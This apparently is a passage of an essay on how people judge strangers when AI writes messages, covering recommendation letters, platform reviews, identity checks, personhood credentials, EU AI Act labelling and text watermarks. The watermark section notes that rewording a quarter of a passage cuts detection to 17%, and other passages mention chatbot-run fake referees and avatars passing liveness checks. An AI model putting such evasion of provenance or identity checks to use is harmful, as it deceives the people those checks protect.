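To test the value of recommendations, Kessler and Sara Heller gave randomly chosen young workers a short letter from their summer job supervisor. Being given a letter raised employment by 4.5% over the next year and earnings by 4.9% over four years. Kessler estimates that including the letter in an application had a larger effect, 10% to 15%, presumably because many of the young people never used theirs. Some of these jobs and earnings might otherwise have gone to applicants without a letter.

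There is less evidence on how far employers have switched. Molnar reports in The Conversation that employers already discount cover letters and rely more on supervisors' recommendations and contacts made in person, but gives no figures. On Freelancer.com, employers started giving proposals less weight and past reviews slightly more, but those data are from 2023 and cover small coding jobs.

Meetings can replace the evidence of interest that tailored letters used to give. A candidate can generate hundreds of these letters in an afternoon, but an hour spent having coffee with an employee can't go to another application. Kessler thinks that offering to attend an interview in person, when a video call would do, shows interest for the same reason. A viewing gives the flat hunter even more evidence, because it shows that the flat exists and that the advertiser can open the door.

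People can game both. A supervisor may praise a poor worker to get rid of them, and a candidate can invent a referee whose emails are answered by a chatbot. A swindler can book a flat for a weekend and show it to twenty prospective tenants. Phoning the referee's company would expose the fake referee, and checking the land registry would expose the swindler, but insincere praise from a real supervisor is much harder to catch.

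Recommendations also favour people who already know someone. In a recruitment drive in Malawi, Lori Beaman, Niall Keleher and Jeremy Magruder found that men referred few women for a job, even though they could find qualified women when asked to. Employers can't meet every applicant either, since half an hour with each of 60 people takes 30 hours. They have to shortlist somehow, and applicants without a contact may never get the chance to make a good impression in person.

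### Reputation on platforms

A platform's ratings can show strangers how a seller treated previous customers, and they give the seller a reputation to lose. In an experiment that Paul Resnick and colleagues published in 2006, an established eBay seller offered matched sets of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when he used his usual name.

A good reputation deters a seller from cheating only if it is worth more than the money gained by cheating. If it brings in an extra €80 a month, a seller who steals a €700 deposit loses the reputation but gains the equivalent of nearly nine months of that extra income. A seller who plans to leave the platform sooner than that gains by cheating.

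Perret and colleagues' model of trust includes a player who cooperates until the partner stops checking every deal, then cheats every time. If the partner then checks one deal in five, the player gets away with cheating four times on average before being caught. Sellers can also write their own reviews with a chatbot, so a rating is more trustworthy if the platform ties it to a confirmed purchase.

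Newcomers have no ratings and may have to undercut everyone else to get some. The same is true of an owner who lets one flat every few years. A long record on one site is little use on another unless the sites share their data.

### Verified identity

A platform can ask users for an official document and compare it with a selfie or a live video. This shows that someone of that name exists and gives a cheated customer a name to report to the police, but it doesn't show that the person owns a flat they advertise.

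AI has made these checks easier to beat. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) notes that copying a pose on request during a live call used to be reasonable evidence of a real person, but lifelike avatars can increasingly do this too. A scammer can also use someone else's documents.

Even an imperfect check is informative if dishonest people avoid it. Suppose 60 honest and 40 dishonest people advertise flats, and the site offers optional verification:

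| Advertisers | Honest | Dishonest | Share who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 45 | 4 | 92% |
| Unverified | 15 | 36 | 29% |

Without the check, a flat hunter would give every advertiser a 60% chance of being honest. With it, they can safely deal with most of the honest owners, but the 15 honest owners who didn't verify look worse than before. Some may have had no choice, because around 850 million people worldwide have no official identification, according to a figure Adler and colleagues cite.

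Showing people's names can also do harm. Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent Airbnb hosts requests that differed only in the guest's name. Hosts accepted guests with distinctively African-American names about 16% less often than guests with distinctively white ones. A site can avoid some of this discrimination by checking names without displaying them.

### Proof of being one person

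Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, digital certificates that show the holder is a real person without giving their name. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one, usually after they appear in person or present a physical document. The holder keeps it on a phone. When they join a rental site, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that they have a valid credential without revealing which one.

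The site then knows the holder by a pseudonym. A credential always produces the same pseudonym on that site, so a banned swindler can't use the same credential to return. It produces a different pseudonym on every other site, so neither the sites nor the issuer can link the person's activities. The design relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography.

Personhood credentials would make automated fraud more expensive. Suppose one fake account in 50 brings in a €700 deposit before the site closes it. Each account then earns €14 on average, so the fraud is profitable if accounts are free but loses money if each one requires a stolen credential that costs €20. If one account in ten succeeds, the average rises to €70 and the fraud is profitable again. Adler and colleagues warn that people could steal or buy credentials, so the protection depends partly on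 their black-market price.

Credentials would also help readers tell how many people are trying to cheat them. If a site limits each person to one account, a swindler who would otherwise run ten accounts looks like one swindler to the flat hunter.

A credential that verifies an account holder is human doesn't show who writes the messages. Someone can sign up in person and then let a chatbot write from the account. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating site that forbids this but struggles to detect it. An employer also can't use the credential to check whether a verified applicant has the degree they mention.

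The best-known system in use is World, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. Its Orb, a spherical camera, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they haven't enrolled before. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) reports that in October 2026 World made its check available to Zoom's business customers and offered to place Orbs in their offices. Some of the first financial firms to try the check had bought World's digital token, either directly or through their cryptocurrency arms, so their interest is weak evidence that other employers will want it.

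Access is still uneven. People in more than 150 countries can download World's app, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human. Other issuers could rely on official documents instead of iris scans, but that would exclude people without such documents, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents.

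People who prefer not to enrol may also come under pressure to do so. Adler and colleagues expect that trustworthy people will want their AI agents to prove they work for someone trustworthy, which will make agents without such proof look suspicious. The same logic applies to people, so a voluntary check can become hard to refuse.

### Labels on AI text

The transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of these duties unchanged, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Companies whose systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

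AI companies must put a machine-readable mark in the text their systems generate. Organizations and professionals who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must visibly label it as AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Hardly any messages between strangers need a visible label. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), private correspondence doesn't count as published text, even if it is professional. So a generated cover letter needs no label, and neither does a chatbot's draft that an owner reviews and sends. But if an AI agent answers enquiries by itself, its maker must design it to disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for.

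#### What a watermark shows

The invisible marks cover more text, including text that people use in private messages. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method. When Claude could just as well write "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally determines the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the preceding few words determine it instead. Someone with the key can check how well a text's words fit the key.

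As a simplified example, suppose half of a human writer's word choices fit the key by chance, and 70% of Claude's do. Out of 100 choices, human text would fit about 50 times, give or take 5, so a score of 70 would almost certainly mean that Claude was involved. Out of 16 choices, human text would fit about 8 times, give or take 2, so a human could easily score 11, Claude's average, by luck, which is why a landlord's three-sentence reply is too short to test.

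Text watermarks are fragile, as OpenAI's own tests show. Its detector catches about 80% of marked passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection drops to 17% after 25% of the words are changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

Suppose OpenAI's models wrote 400 of 1,000 such passages and people wrote the rest. The watermark detector would flag 320 of the AI passages and 6 of the human ones, so 98% of the flagged passages would be AI-written. If senders changed a quarter of the words, it would flag only 68 of the AI passages. The other 332 would make up 36% of the unflagged passages, close to the 40% a reader would have assumed without the test, so the lack of a watermark is only weak evidence that a person wrote a passage.

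A watermark also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Anthropic says a translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word, while light proofreading may change too little for the mark to be detectable. The test could therefore flag an honest owner who has Claude translate a reply from Portuguese, and it would miss a swindler who writes fluent English by hand. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same problem for press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts.

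#### Whether honesty pays

The Commission argues that disclosure reduces deception and fraud, helps people decide how much to rely on what they read, and protects trust in society. But readers penalize senders who admit to using AI and rarely notice those who hide it, which Molnar calls a moral dilemma.

A fall in trust after disclosure may be justified. If a reader assumed that an applicant had spent an evening on a letter, learning otherwise corrects a false belief. The penalty is unfair because it falls only on people who disclose. Disclosure rules that bind everyone could remove this unfairness, provided that hiding AI use is risky enough. In the earlier example of an owner who uses a chatbot, the owner did better by hiding it as long as the chance of exposure was below two-thirds. If every reader ran a detector that caught 80% of users, owners would do better to admit using AI, but if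 it caught only 17%, they would do better to hide it.

For now the chance is probably closer to the lower figure, and most readers can't run the test. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to its detector first.

Legal duties to mark AI text at least solve a competition problem between AI companies. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI dropped an earlier plan to watermark ChatGPT's text after almost 30% of users in a survey said they would use it less if it did. Users have less reason to leave if rival chatbots mark their text too. About 190 organizations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, have signed the EU's code of practice on marking and labelling.

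### Trust and assurance

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguished trust from assurance. Trust, in his sense, means expecting someone to behave well because of their character or their goodwill towards you. Assurance means expecting it because someone is checking them or because they would lose too much by cheating. He imagined a person with a machine in their throat that forces them to swallow a thousand needles whenever they break a promise. Anyone who knows about the machine can rely on this person's promises without having any opinion of their character.

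A letting agency that holds the deposit and a site that can permanently ban a swindler both provide assurance. A supervisor's recommendation mostly supports trust, because it is evidence of what the candidate is like. Hardin's definition of trust includes some of what Yamagishi calls assurance, since a person who wants a relationship to continue has an incentive to behave well.

Yamagishi used the distinction to explain why Japanese people expressed less trust in most people than Americans did, even though Japan seemed very cooperative. He argued that stable groups in Japan watched their members so closely that people could rely on one another within the group and had little need to learn to judge outsiders. If he is right, widespread verification could keep people safe but give them little practice at trusting others.

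The opposite prediction is that verification gives people more good experiences with strangers, from which they learn that most people are decent. The updating rule can express both predictions with one addition, the share *c* of a good outcome that someone credits to the other person rather than to the safeguard:

new *t* = old *t* + *w* × *c* × (*x* − old *t*).

If *t* is 0.60 and *w* is 0.05, an honest deal without safeguards raises *t* to 0.62. If a safeguard protects the deal and the tenant gives the owner only a quarter of the credit, *t* rises to 0.605. But if the safeguard lets the tenant make ten such deals instead of one, *t* reaches about 0.65. If the tenant gives the safeguard all the credit, *t* stays at 0.60 however many deals they make.

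#### Evidence that safeguards weaken trust

Experiments by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan, published in 2002, suggest that *c* can be low. People who had cooperated under binding contracts tended to credit the contract rather than their partner, so they had little trust in that partner once the contract was gone. Non-binding contracts did less damage because partners kept to them by choice. However, these experiments measured trust in a particular partner rather than in strangers generally.

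Yamagishi's 1988 comparison of American and Japanese students fits his theory. The Japanese students contributed less to a shared pot than the Americans when nobody could punish free-riders, but about as much when somebody could. Students in the two countries differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that living under close supervision caused the gap.

#### Evidence that safeguards build trust

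For *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had people play repeated games with the same partner. Some matches were long enough to make cooperation worthwhile, because a cheated partner could retaliate, and others were too short. Everyone then played single games with strangers, in which nobody could retaliate. Players from the long matches were more generous and more trusting, so good behaviour learned under incentives carried over to strangers without them.

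*Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (2015), by the sociologist Ko Kuwabara, compared several safeguards in a simulated online market. Reputation systems strengthened generalized trust and trustworthiness, while contracts and repeated dealings with the same partner did not. In a separate survey experiment, eBay users who had just recalled their feedback scores were more trusting and trustworthy. Kuwabara argues that the pressure from a reputation is diffuse, so people can still see good behaviour as a sign of good character.

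The two studies disagree about repeated dealings, and both measured short-term effects in settings without AI-written messages. But Kuwabara, like Malhotra and Murnighan, found that people learn more from good behaviour when the other person could have behaved badly. People also need to know whom they are dealing with. In Jiang and colleagues' trust games, only players who could see which partners were bots formed separate beliefs about bots and humans.

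A flat hunter with a month's rent at stake is safer if an agency holds the deposit than if an owner with good reviews does. But an owner who holds the deposit could keep it, so a tenant who gets it back has a reason to think better of strangers.
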